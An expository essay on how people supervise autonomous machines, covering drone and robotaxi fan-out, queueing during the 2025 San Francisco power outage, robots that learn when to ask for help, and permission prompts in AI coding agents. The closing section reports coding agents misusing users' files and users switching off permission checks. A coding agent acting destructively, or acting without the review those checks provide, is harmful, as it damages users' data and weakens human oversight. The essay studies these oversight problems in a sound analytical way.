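Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the equation:

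fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each delivery robot waits an average of 10 seconds for the operator, fan-out falls from 5 to 60 / 25 + 1 = 3.4.

A machine may wait because the operator is helping another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. The equation counts both kinds of waiting the same way, though it fits the second better, because the operator loses 10 seconds by overlooking a problem for that long but loses no time while helping another machine. Cummings and Mitchell present the result only as an upper limit on how many vehicles one person could control, not as a prediction.

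To measure the waits, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, but the operators had to change the plans when targets or threats changed, and to answer questions from commanders. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

Each operator had one of four kinds of computer support, with three operators per kind. The simplest was a table of times, and the next showed the same information as a graphical timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

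Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for the operator to notice a problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 82 seconds while the operator worked on a solution. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was doing nothing else, so operators often had time to help but did not know a drone needed it.

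Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out in the harder session by 36% with the most automated version of the computer support and by up to 67% with the others. The version with suggestions did badly because operators kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that were already in trouble.

With three people per version, these percentages are very rough. Nine of the 12 participants had piloting experience, but none had operated a real drone, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The importance of unnoticed problems is a firmer result because it appeared at both levels of difficulty. A drone that called for help clearly could avoid much of this waiting, but its request might still have to queue.

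### Queues and utilization

Utilization is the share of an operator's time spent actively serving requests. Keeping it far below 100% helps limit delays, because requests arrive irregularly. When several come together, some have to wait, and the operator cannot use earlier idle time to serve them.

The standard model of a single-server queue assumes that requests arrive at random and that the time needed to answer them also varies at random, with many short answers and a few long ones. If *u* is the utilization and *s* the average time per answer, the mean wait before the operator starts on a request is

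*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

If an operator takes an average of 30 seconds to answer a request, 84 requests an hour produce 70% utilization and a mean wait of 30 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 70 seconds. At 108 requests an hour, utilization is 90% and the mean wait is 30 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 270 seconds. The wait is almost four times as long with 29% more requests.

| Utilization | Mean wait with one operator | Mean wait with ten operators sharing one queue |
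|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 570 seconds | 50 seconds |

The last column shows why a company should let any free operator answer any vehicle. If ten operators each look after their own vehicles, the waits are those in the middle column, because one operator may have a queue while another sits idle. If they share a queue, a request waits only when all ten are busy. More consistent answer times would also shorten the waits. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the single operator's waits would be half as long.

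The model assumes that operators work equally fast and well however busy they are. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including a missile-control simulation by Cummings and Guerlain, in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings tested this with 74 people supervising a mixed group of simulated vehicles. Busier operators took longer to attend to a vehicle, and a computer model predicted the results better when it included this relationship. Real waits may therefore grow faster than the table suggests.

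In the queueing formula, waits rise ever more steeply as utilization increases, with no threshold at 70%. That figure comes from military simulations, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying specific results to other kinds of work.

Very low utilization can make operators bored and complacent, as in the monitoring experiments. But in one simulation of long, quiet missions, operators kept themselves much busier than the mission required, and their performance did not necessarily suffer.

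### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate driverless vehicles how they use remote staff, and published their replies. Most of these staff give advice. They might answer a car's query about whether a road is closed, or approve its proposed path around an obstacle. The car keeps steering and braking, and its software determines whether to follow the advice. In remote driving, by contrast, a person controls the car's movement from a distance.

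Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Tesla's staff can drive its vehicles as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road. The company said it had never used the tool outside training.

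The distinction affects how much latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote operator, is acceptable. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels four metres in that time. The companies' average latencies ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines.

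Nobody has established how much latency would make advice dangerous. A person usually takes far longer to answer than the latency, and Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". The car has to stay safe while it waits. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the motorway.

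Advice can still cause dangerous driving. Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with the bus's stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but the Waymo car followed it.

When a Waymo car sends a request for help, software assigns it to an available agent with the right training, who answers and returns to the pool. Agents do not watch the cars, so the system avoids the delay in noticing a vehicle in trouble, which caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment. But it relies on the car to detect that it needs help, and a car will not send a request if its software misjudges the situation with high confidence.

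### Seventy people for three thousand cars

According to Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it would be a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help themselves before an agent answers.

Waymo reported that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, or fewer if some of the cars are parked or charging. This ratio isn't enough to establish Waymo's fan-out or to conclude that its cars rarely need help.

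The figures don't support that conclusion, because the same staffing ratio is compatible with very different rates of requests. Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds on average and agents are busy 70% of the time. Seventy agents could then answer 5,880 requests an hour. According to Waymo's own account of remote assistance (Waymo, 2026), its cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour, so the agents could answer one request for every four miles driven. If the cars need an answer only every 400 miles, the agents are nearly always free.

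Older evidence is also hard to interpret. In its original letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2021 Reuters report in which a former Waymo remote operator described intervening about 30 times a day. That would be once every 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" of its driving system in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. The office calls the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures may measure different things.

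Motional told Markey that in 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped cars get around unusual stationary obstacles, and that better lane-changing software has since cut that share to about 6%. A company can therefore remove a common reason for asking, though we can't tell from the share whether the total number of requests fell.

Only Zoox described managing its fleet according to how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it adds staff, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

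### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

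Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above usual and agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or bring them back to its depots.

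The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car later drove on by itself. People had to collect the other cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had declined to give the number of stops at a hearing three weeks before the filing, citing trade secrets.

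The filing counts over 1,500 stops by 829 cars, or about two per car, although SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, describes them as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo also notes that some cars were not stopped at dark signals but were stuck in traffic or behind other stationary vehicles. The filing does not separate these from the cars waiting for an agent, so the share of stops caused by the backlog is unknown.

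Even so, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on two calls, including one to the substation fire. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, so they had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually handle one, but the arrangement for doubtful cases failed. According to the filing, the cars wait until an agent has dealt with their request, whereas Waymo told Markey that cars usually resolve their own questions before an agent replies. Requests for confirmation at dark signals seem to have been an exception. The first version of Friday, the Electric Elves' meeting assistant, also waited for replies without a time limit.

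The outage may also have cut some cars off from their remote agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. If cars did lose their connection, the outage increased the number of requests and also made them harder for agents to answer.

### When every car asks at once

A company can staff a remote centre very efficiently if its cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry that blocks one car while hundreds of others drive on. The total number of requests then stays fairly steady, and becomes steadier in relative terms as the fleet grows.

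In an invented example, 20 agents support 800 cars. Each car normally drives for 30 minutes between requests, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about 13 agents are busy, and the number rarely rises above 20 by chance. During a power cut, the cars meet dark traffic signals and drive for only 7.5 minutes between requests.

| | Normal evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out of one agent | 61 | 16 |
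| Most cars that 20 agents can keep going | 1,220 | 320 |
| Average wait for an agent | Less than 1 second | 12 minutes |
| Cars waiting at any moment | Hardly any | 480 |

Twenty agents can give at most 2,400 answers an hour, which is three for each of the 800 cars. A car therefore gets an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for 7.5 of those minutes, spends half a minute being helped and waits for the other 12. At any moment, 60% of the fleet is stopped, waiting for an agent, although each car needs help only four times as often as usual.

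A larger company with 8,000 cars and 200 agents would still have 60% of its cars waiting, because the power cut affects them all at once. Sharing agents between vehicles works only when some vehicles don't need help while others do. A company with cars in several cities has some protection, since its agents can switch to the city with the outage, but a regional disaster or a software fault could affect many cities at once.

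To keep all 800 cars moving, the company would need at least 50 agents, and more to allow for random variation. On a normal evening, three-quarters of them would have nothing to do. One agent for every 40 cars is more than enough in normal conditions but far too few in a power cut, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of whether a company has enough staff. A regulator would also have to ask how much requests can rise during a citywide problem.

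The real situation was worse than this example in one respect, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed this and noted that agents may have to release particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting for permission.

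The power cut also changes whether a request is worth making. Suppose a confirmation prevents an average loss of $1 from crashes and near misses, and a stopped car costs its passengers and the surrounding traffic $0.50 a minute. On a normal evening, the car waits about half a minute, which costs $0.25, so it should ask. In the power cut it waits 12.5 minutes, which costs $6.25, and its request also makes every car behind it in the queue wait longer.

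A car should therefore ask less readily when the queue is long, as Friday did in the simulation where keeping colleagues waiting had serious consequences. It should first drop routine confirmations, where it is already nearly sure. It should still wait for help at the few dark intersections that are dangerous enough to justify a long delay, since crossing may be riskier than usual in a blackout, with other drivers behaving erratically.

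### What Waymo changed

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and lets them cross with fewer confirmations. In effect, one person answers a question for hundreds of cars that would otherwise each have sent a request. The company has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can respond sooner. In December, it suspended service almost an hour after the surge began.

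At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had also introduced a form of triage for operational problems and given its hotline dispatchers more training. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives would not disclose how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote operators to cars, or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the outage an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This seems right, since the requests built up over most of an hour and the company could have withdrawn its cars earlier. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiment,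 thinks the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operators.

Waymo's changes should help in the next power cut, although the company has published no results from one. They are less likely to help when cars request assistance for other reasons. After an earthquake, for example, cars might meet debris, closed roads and people directing traffic by hand. No single message from headquarters could cover all of these situations, so many cars would need individual answers at the same time, possibly over a damaged cellular network. A company can prepare by giving cars a way to get out of traffic without an answer, and by taking them out of service before a queue of requests forms.

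## Robots that work within a budget of human help

A remote agent who guides a robotaxi around a double-parked lorry may have to do the same for another car an hour later. If the cars could learn from the agent's guidance, the second one would not need help. Robots that learn from help can need a lot of it at first, so researchers have looked for ways to limit how much of a person's time they take.

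### Learning from takeovers

A robot can learn a task by imitation. A person steers it through the task several times, and a neural network learns to predict what the person would do in each situation. When the robot works alone, a small error puts it in a situation slightly different from any in the demonstrations, where its next error is likely to be larger, and the errors build up. If a person takes over at that point, the recovery becomes a new example in the robot's training data.

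When a robot learns from the help it gets, a request is worth more than the break-even rule implies, because the rule counts only the error the person prevents now. A $2.50 request that prevents no error still pays for itself if the robot learns enough to avoid one later request at the same price.

In some methods, such as HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot throughout and decides when to take over. This has all the drawbacks of monitoring, and nobody can watch many robots closely at once. In other methods, the robot estimates when it needs help and asks for it.

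Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define supervisor burden as the time a person spends switching control plus the time spent in control. If *N* is the number of takeovers, *S* the time it takes to switch into control and back again, and *D* the average time in control, the burden is

*B* = *N* × (*S* + *D*).

Suppose switching into control and back takes as long as 30 of the robot's actions. A person who takes over ten times for two actions each has a burden of 10 × (30 + 2) = 320. If the person takes over twice for ten actions each, the robot still gets 20 actions to learn from, but the burden is 2 × (30 + 10) = 80.

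LazyDAgger is designed to make human takeovers fewer and longer. Its predecessor, SafeDAgger, predicts how much the robot's next action would differ from the person's. It gives the person control when the predicted difference rises above a threshold and returns control to the robot when the difference falls below it, so control switches back and forth if the difference hovers around the threshold. LazyDAgger uses a lower threshold for returning control to the robot, much as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18°C and leave it on until 20°C. While the person is in control, it also compares the robot's proposed action with what the person does, instead of predicting the difference.

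In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger switched control between the robot and its supervisor 60% less often than SafeDAgger on average, though the supervisor was a computer program. LazyDAgger also made 60% fewer switches when a real robot handled fabric, and the robot succeeded more often than it did with SafeDAgger.

### ThriftyDAgger's target rate

The designer of a LazyDAgger robot still has to find good thresholds by trial and error. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the person choose a target rate of requests, such as 1% of time steps, and calculates the thresholds from that.

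ThriftyDAgger requests help if a situation is too novel or too risky. To estimate novelty, it trains five neural networks on different random samples of the person's demonstrations and measures the variance of the actions they output. These actions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. To estimate risk, it uses another network to predict the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current position, slightly discounting later success. Risk is 1 minus this prediction.

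The robot needs both estimates because a familiar situation can still be difficult. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The robot might have seen many examples of a ring close to the cylinder and still wedge the ring against the side.

For a target of 1%, ThriftyDAgger sets the novelty threshold at the level that only 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded, and sets the risk threshold the same way, so together they could trigger requests in up to 2% of situations. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's own and the risk has fallen below its median. After each attempt at the task, ThriftyDAgger recalculates the thresholds for requesting help and retrains the robot.

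These thresholds depend on how a situation compares with earlier ones, not on how serious a mistake would be. A robot may therefore request too little help if it fails constantly and too much if it rarely fails.

Hoque and colleagues began with 30 demonstrations of the ring task and then trained the robot for 10,000 time steps with a person available to take over. These are the totals for that training, followed by the robot's success rate when it worked alone:

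| Method | Takeovers | Actions by the person | Success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

The target limited how often the robot could ask for help, but not how long the person stayed in control. ThriftyDAgger made fewer than one request per 100 time steps, yet the person controlled the arm for 42% of training. LazyDAgger made almost the same number of requests and needed less than a quarter as many human actions, so its burden was lower no matter how long a switch took. ThriftyDAgger's burden was lower than SafeDAgger's only if switching into control and back took longer than about ten actions.

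The extra time gave the person a much better robot. Having more examples to learn from may explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty estimate received 2,555 actions from the person, more than HG-DAgger did, and succeeded only 49% of the time.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game, which they had to leave whenever a robot requested help. With ThriftyDAgger, they dealt with an average of 7.9 requests and found 33 pairs, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With LazyDAgger, they dealt with 10 requests and found 21 pairs, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. This time ThriftyDAgger also required the fewest human actions.

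With HG-DAgger, the participants gave up the card game to watch the robots continuously, but the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. Participants also found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suspect that watching three robots at once was hard, and that SafeDAgger's frequent switches were annoying.

A robot can also learn from people's opinions of its requests. In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan had students help train a simulated car. After each request, the student said whether the car had been right to ask and whether the takeover had gone better than the previous one. The students were involved in 39.5% of the training steps, compared with 100% for methods that required constant watching. They rated the concentration needed at 1.6 out of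 5, compared with at least 4.5 for the other methods, and reported less anxiety.

### Return on human effort

Several robots may need help when only one person is free. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score and sends free people to the robots with the highest scores. Each person has to stay for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is available.

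The recommended version gives priority to robots that are stuck, then to those that are uncertain what to do, and then to those likely to get stuck. Early in training, however, stuck robots get a priority score of zero. Resetting a robot that will soon fall over again teaches it nothing, so the person's time is better spent showing other robots what to do.

Hoque and colleagues judge each method by its return on human effort:

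(people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

The reward measures how well the robots do their tasks. With 100 simulated robots, the recommended version achieved a return up to 8.8 times as high as the comparison methods did.

A company that maximised the return on human effort could easily give its robots too little help, whatever their fan-out. Suppose ten people supervise 100 robots, which earn a total reward of 10,000 with 1,000 minutes of help or 11,000 with 2,000 minutes. The extra help lowers the return from about 1.0 to 0.55. But if each unit of reward is worth $1 and each minute of help costs $0.50, the net gain rises from $9,500 to $10,000, so the extra help is worth paying for. The formula is still useful for comparing ways to allocate people's time, although it leaves out the time they lose when they switch between robots.

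### When the agent corrects the person

In shared control, the agent can also intervene in what the person is doing. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, trained assistants for two video games, *Super Mario Bros.* and a spacecraft-landing game. Each assistant can replace the player's chosen action before it takes effect. This can prevent a crash, but players may enjoy the game less if they keep losing control.

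One way to protect the player is to limit the assistant to a fixed number of interventions per game. Once it has used them, it has to accept whatever the player does.

A soft limit allows any number of interventions, but the assistant loses points for each one during training, so it learns to intervene only when it expects to gain more than it loses. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into water loses 10. The assistant intervened only if the player was about to step into the water when the penalty was high, but also guided the player towards the goal when it was lower.

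The right penalty depends on how the game awards points, which makes it hard to choose. Tan and colleagues therefore also tried a penalty that adjusts itself to a target rate of interventions. At each time step, the penalty changes by

*a* × (*I* − *r*),

where *I* is 1 if the assistant intervened and 0 if it did not, *r* is the target rate, and *a* is a small constant. If the target is 10% and *a* is 0.01, each intervention raises the penalty by 0.009 and each step without one lowers it by 0.001. The penalty holds steady on average only if the assistant intervenes in a tenth of all steps.

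The fixed penalty worked best. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it produced nearly the best possible score with interventions in 21% of steps. The hard limit did very badly with a slow-reacting player, whose games lasted longer and needed more interventions than the limit allowed. The self-adjusting penalty produced good scores, but the assistant intervened often even when the target was between 0 and 20%, so a player who wants to lose control no more than 10% of the time could not rely on it to stay within that limit.

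All the players were computer programs, including one that repeated its last action 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues assume that people are more satisfied when the assistant intervenes less, but they did not test this.

### Predicting whether help will work

A stuck robot may have little reason to ask for help if the person is unlikely to get it moving again. In the break-even rule, the value of asking depends on both the probability of an error, *p*, and the catch rate, *h*. ThriftyDAgger estimates only the robot's own chances. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to consider both its own chances and the person's.

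One robot explores unfamiliar places such as tunnels, where it can get stuck or keep going over the same ground. A remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to head towards. At each time step, the robot either carries on or sends the operator an alert.

A neural network makes this choice from the robot's recent history, including its speed, the area it has explored, the time since the last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. The network also predicts two values on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicted autonomous progress is how much the robot will explore if left alone, and the network learns to estimate it from periods when the robot was not following an operator's waypoint. Predicted helpfulness is how much an intervention will achieve, and the network learns to estimate it from the area that robots explored after earlier interventions.

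These predictions do not trigger alerts directly. Learning to make them forces the network to pick out information that is also useful for deciding when to ask. The decision itself comes from a separate estimate of the total future reward from sending an alert or carrying on. Jiang and colleagues trained the network on records of 134 simulated missions with these rewards:

| What happens | Reward |
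|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a time step | +1 |
| The explored area does not grow | −1 |
| The operator responds to an alert and the robot makes progress | +6 to +11 |
| The operator responds but the robot makes no progress | −1 |
| The operator does not respond and the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The operator does not respond and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

The exact reward for a successful intervention is

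1 + 10 / (1 + *e*<sup>−Δ</sup>),

where Δ is the increase in explored area. Any progress at all earns at least 6. If the area is in square metres, an increase of 3 earns 10.5, and even an enormous increase cannot earn more than 11. The reward therefore depends much more on whether the intervention worked than on how well it worked.

It doesn't account for the operator's time, and it counts progress that the robot might have made alone as a benefit of the intervention. To measure how much difference help made, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation, each with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with the intervention, so the help usually had some value.

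In further simulations, the learned alerts beat alerts from fixed rules, including a rule that used the two predictions directly. Training the network to make the predictions also helped. When waypoints were modelled on those of novice operators, the robot explored 217 square metres with this extra training and 199 without it.

### Learned alerts, fixed alerts and no alerts

Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people supervise a real Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert if it had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for ten. In the third, the trained network chose when to send alerts.

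The participants also had a second job throughout each session, which was to look at pictures of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its label for each one.

| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
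| NASA-TLX workload | 52 | 44 | 39 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more than with fixed thresholds and 19% more than with no alerts, and people rated their workload lower than in the other two sessions. All four differences were statistically significant.

Most of the alerts that the network avoided would probably have achieved nothing. Multiplying the averages gives about 8.0 successful and 9.0 unsuccessful alerts per session with fixed thresholds, compared with 6.7 and 4.0 with learned alerts. Unsuccessful alerts interrupt operators without result, which can do the same damage as false alarms. The comparison slightly favours the learned alerts, because an alert counted as successful only if the robot made progress before the next one, and less frequent alerts leave more time for that.

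Workload was highest in the session without alerts, even though nothing interrupted the participants. They had to keep looking away from the pictures to check whether the robot was stuck. Several said it was hard to divide their attention between the two jobs, and that alerts spared them some of this checking. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had a similar problem, often failing to notice when a drone needed attention.

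Supervisor burden, as Hoque and colleagues define it, leaves out the work of monitoring. It would be zero for someone who watched a robot for ten minutes and never took over. A person who looks at the map for three seconds in every 15 spends two minutes of a ten-minute session on it, while answering 11 alerts at eight seconds each would take about a minute and a half. The alerts save time only if the person trusts the robot to ask for help and stops checking between alerts, an attitude Meyer and colleagues call reliance. The participants do not seem to have relied on the robot this much, because they still decided when to intervene mainly from what they could see, such as the robot slowing down or returning to a place it had already explored.

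Most of the participants were novices. Experienced operators might know when a robot is likely to get stuck and look at the map only then, so alerts might save them less effort. In the simulations, the learned alerts also beat fixed thresholds when the waypoints were modelled on those of experts, but the simulated operators responded to every alert immediately and had no other work.

The paper also does not report how accurately participants checked the pictures. ThriftyDAgger used a card game to measure how requests for help affected a person's other work. Without a similar measure here, we can't tell whether the alerts helped people with their second task or just made it feel easier.

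### How long to stay in control

After taking over, a person can hand back control at once or keep it for a while in case of further trouble. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices for city pavement robots, such as delivery robots. The AURA system lets a person guide the robot by typing an instruction, drawing a path on the video image or setting a direction and speed, while the robot handles the detailed steering.

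Ma and colleagues ran their test on 29 recorded scenes. A takeover began whenever software detected that the robot's planned path would hit something or go the wrong way. They repeated the test with different assumptions about how long each takeover lasts.

| Length of takeover | Takeovers per minute | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 17.9 | 6.0% |
| 1 second | 9.1 | 14.9% |
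| 2 seconds | 7.0 | 22.4% |
| 3 seconds | 5.9 | 28.0% |

These figures are for a robot that was simply heading for a target point. When takeovers lasted longer, there were fewer of them, because a person still in control could deal with the next problem without another switch. But the person also stayed in control when the robot no longer needed help, so total human time rose.

Supervisor burden can be used to choose between short and long takeovers. Per minute, takeovers of 0.2 seconds require 3.6 seconds of control and 17.9 switches into control and back, while takeovers of three seconds require 16.8 seconds of control and 5.9 switches. The longer takeovers have the lower burden if each switch into control and back takes more than about 1.1 seconds. A remote operator who has to work out what a robot is doing will nearly always need longer than that.

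The trade-off was milder when the person could draw a path, with the share of human control rising only from 4.5% at 0.2 seconds to 9.7% at three seconds. All these figures depend on the software determining when the robot needed help, and no real operator had to notice a problem or recover from a distraction. In a small 2.8-kilometre trial on real pavements, people controlled AURA 1.7% of the time, compared with 10% to 17% for three other systems.

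### Blending control or taking over

The person and the robot can also steer at the same moment. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested this with a robot arm that follows spoken-style instructions using a large pretrained model. The robot worked alone until the person moved a joystick, and then one of three rules determined how to combine their commands:

- Under takeover, the robot followed only the person's command.
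- Under equal blending, it moved according to the average of the two commands.
- Under agreement-based blending, the person's share depended on the angle between the commands. The person had almost no influence if both pointed the same way, half if they were at right angles, and almost complete control if they were opposite.

Fourteen people tried all three rules in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm for tasks such as stacking cups. They also tried full teleoperation, in which they controlled every movement themselves.

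| | Success in simulation | Success with real arm | Workload in simulation | Workload with real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8% | 8% | None | None |
| Full teleoperation | 44% | 35% | 49 | 54 |
| Takeover | 66% | 77% | 32 | 36 |
| Equal blending | 44% | 64% | 53 | 39 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75% | 67% | 31 | 41 |

The robot rarely succeeded alone, and people did not do well without it either, but together they usually succeeded. With the real arm, all three ways of sharing control led to more successes and a lower workload than full teleoperation, and people steered less than half the time.

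Equal blending did not help in simulation. One task required a long movement opposite to the direction the robot had chosen, and averaging two equal and opposite commands leaves the arm still. People steered 47% of the time under this rule and 100% of the time under full teleoperation, but they rated the workload about equally high. Time in control is therefore a poor measure of effort when the person has to work against the robot.

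Zhou and colleagues also worked with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who had extensive experience with robot arms. Sharing control made him about 16% faster with the real arm and no less successful. Yet he rated his workload higher when he shared control (37 to 44) than under full teleoperation (28), and he liked full teleoperation best. He had no training with the shared methods, and practice might have changed his mind. But he evidently did not see time at the controls only as a burden, so a system designed to minimise it would have given him less of what he wanted.

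## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on a person's computer. The programmer describes a goal, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes. Some commands can do lasting damage, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, so many coding agents ask for permission before they act.

Coding agents usually ask for approval with a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops in manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer then allows or refuses the action, and can sometimes tell the agent not to ask about similar ones again. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such prompts in 15 of 21 agent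 products. They point out that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts.

Each prompt takes only a few seconds to answer, but a programmer who answers dozens may develop approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less scrutiny as they accumulate. Hospital staff who get too many alerts have much the same problem.

Even an attentive programmer may be unable to tell what a command will do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user let actions run without checking them, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (a few cases involved both). People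 don't usually file reports when a prompt prevents an accident, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often prompts work.

### What approval rates can tell us

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's announcement of August 2026. In March, the company put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them if one in 1,000 was for a harmful action.

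Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also gives programmers more to disagree with. They can reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way. The rejections do at least show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes.

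Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. Many programmers will therefore work without any review unless they have a better system for it.

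Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

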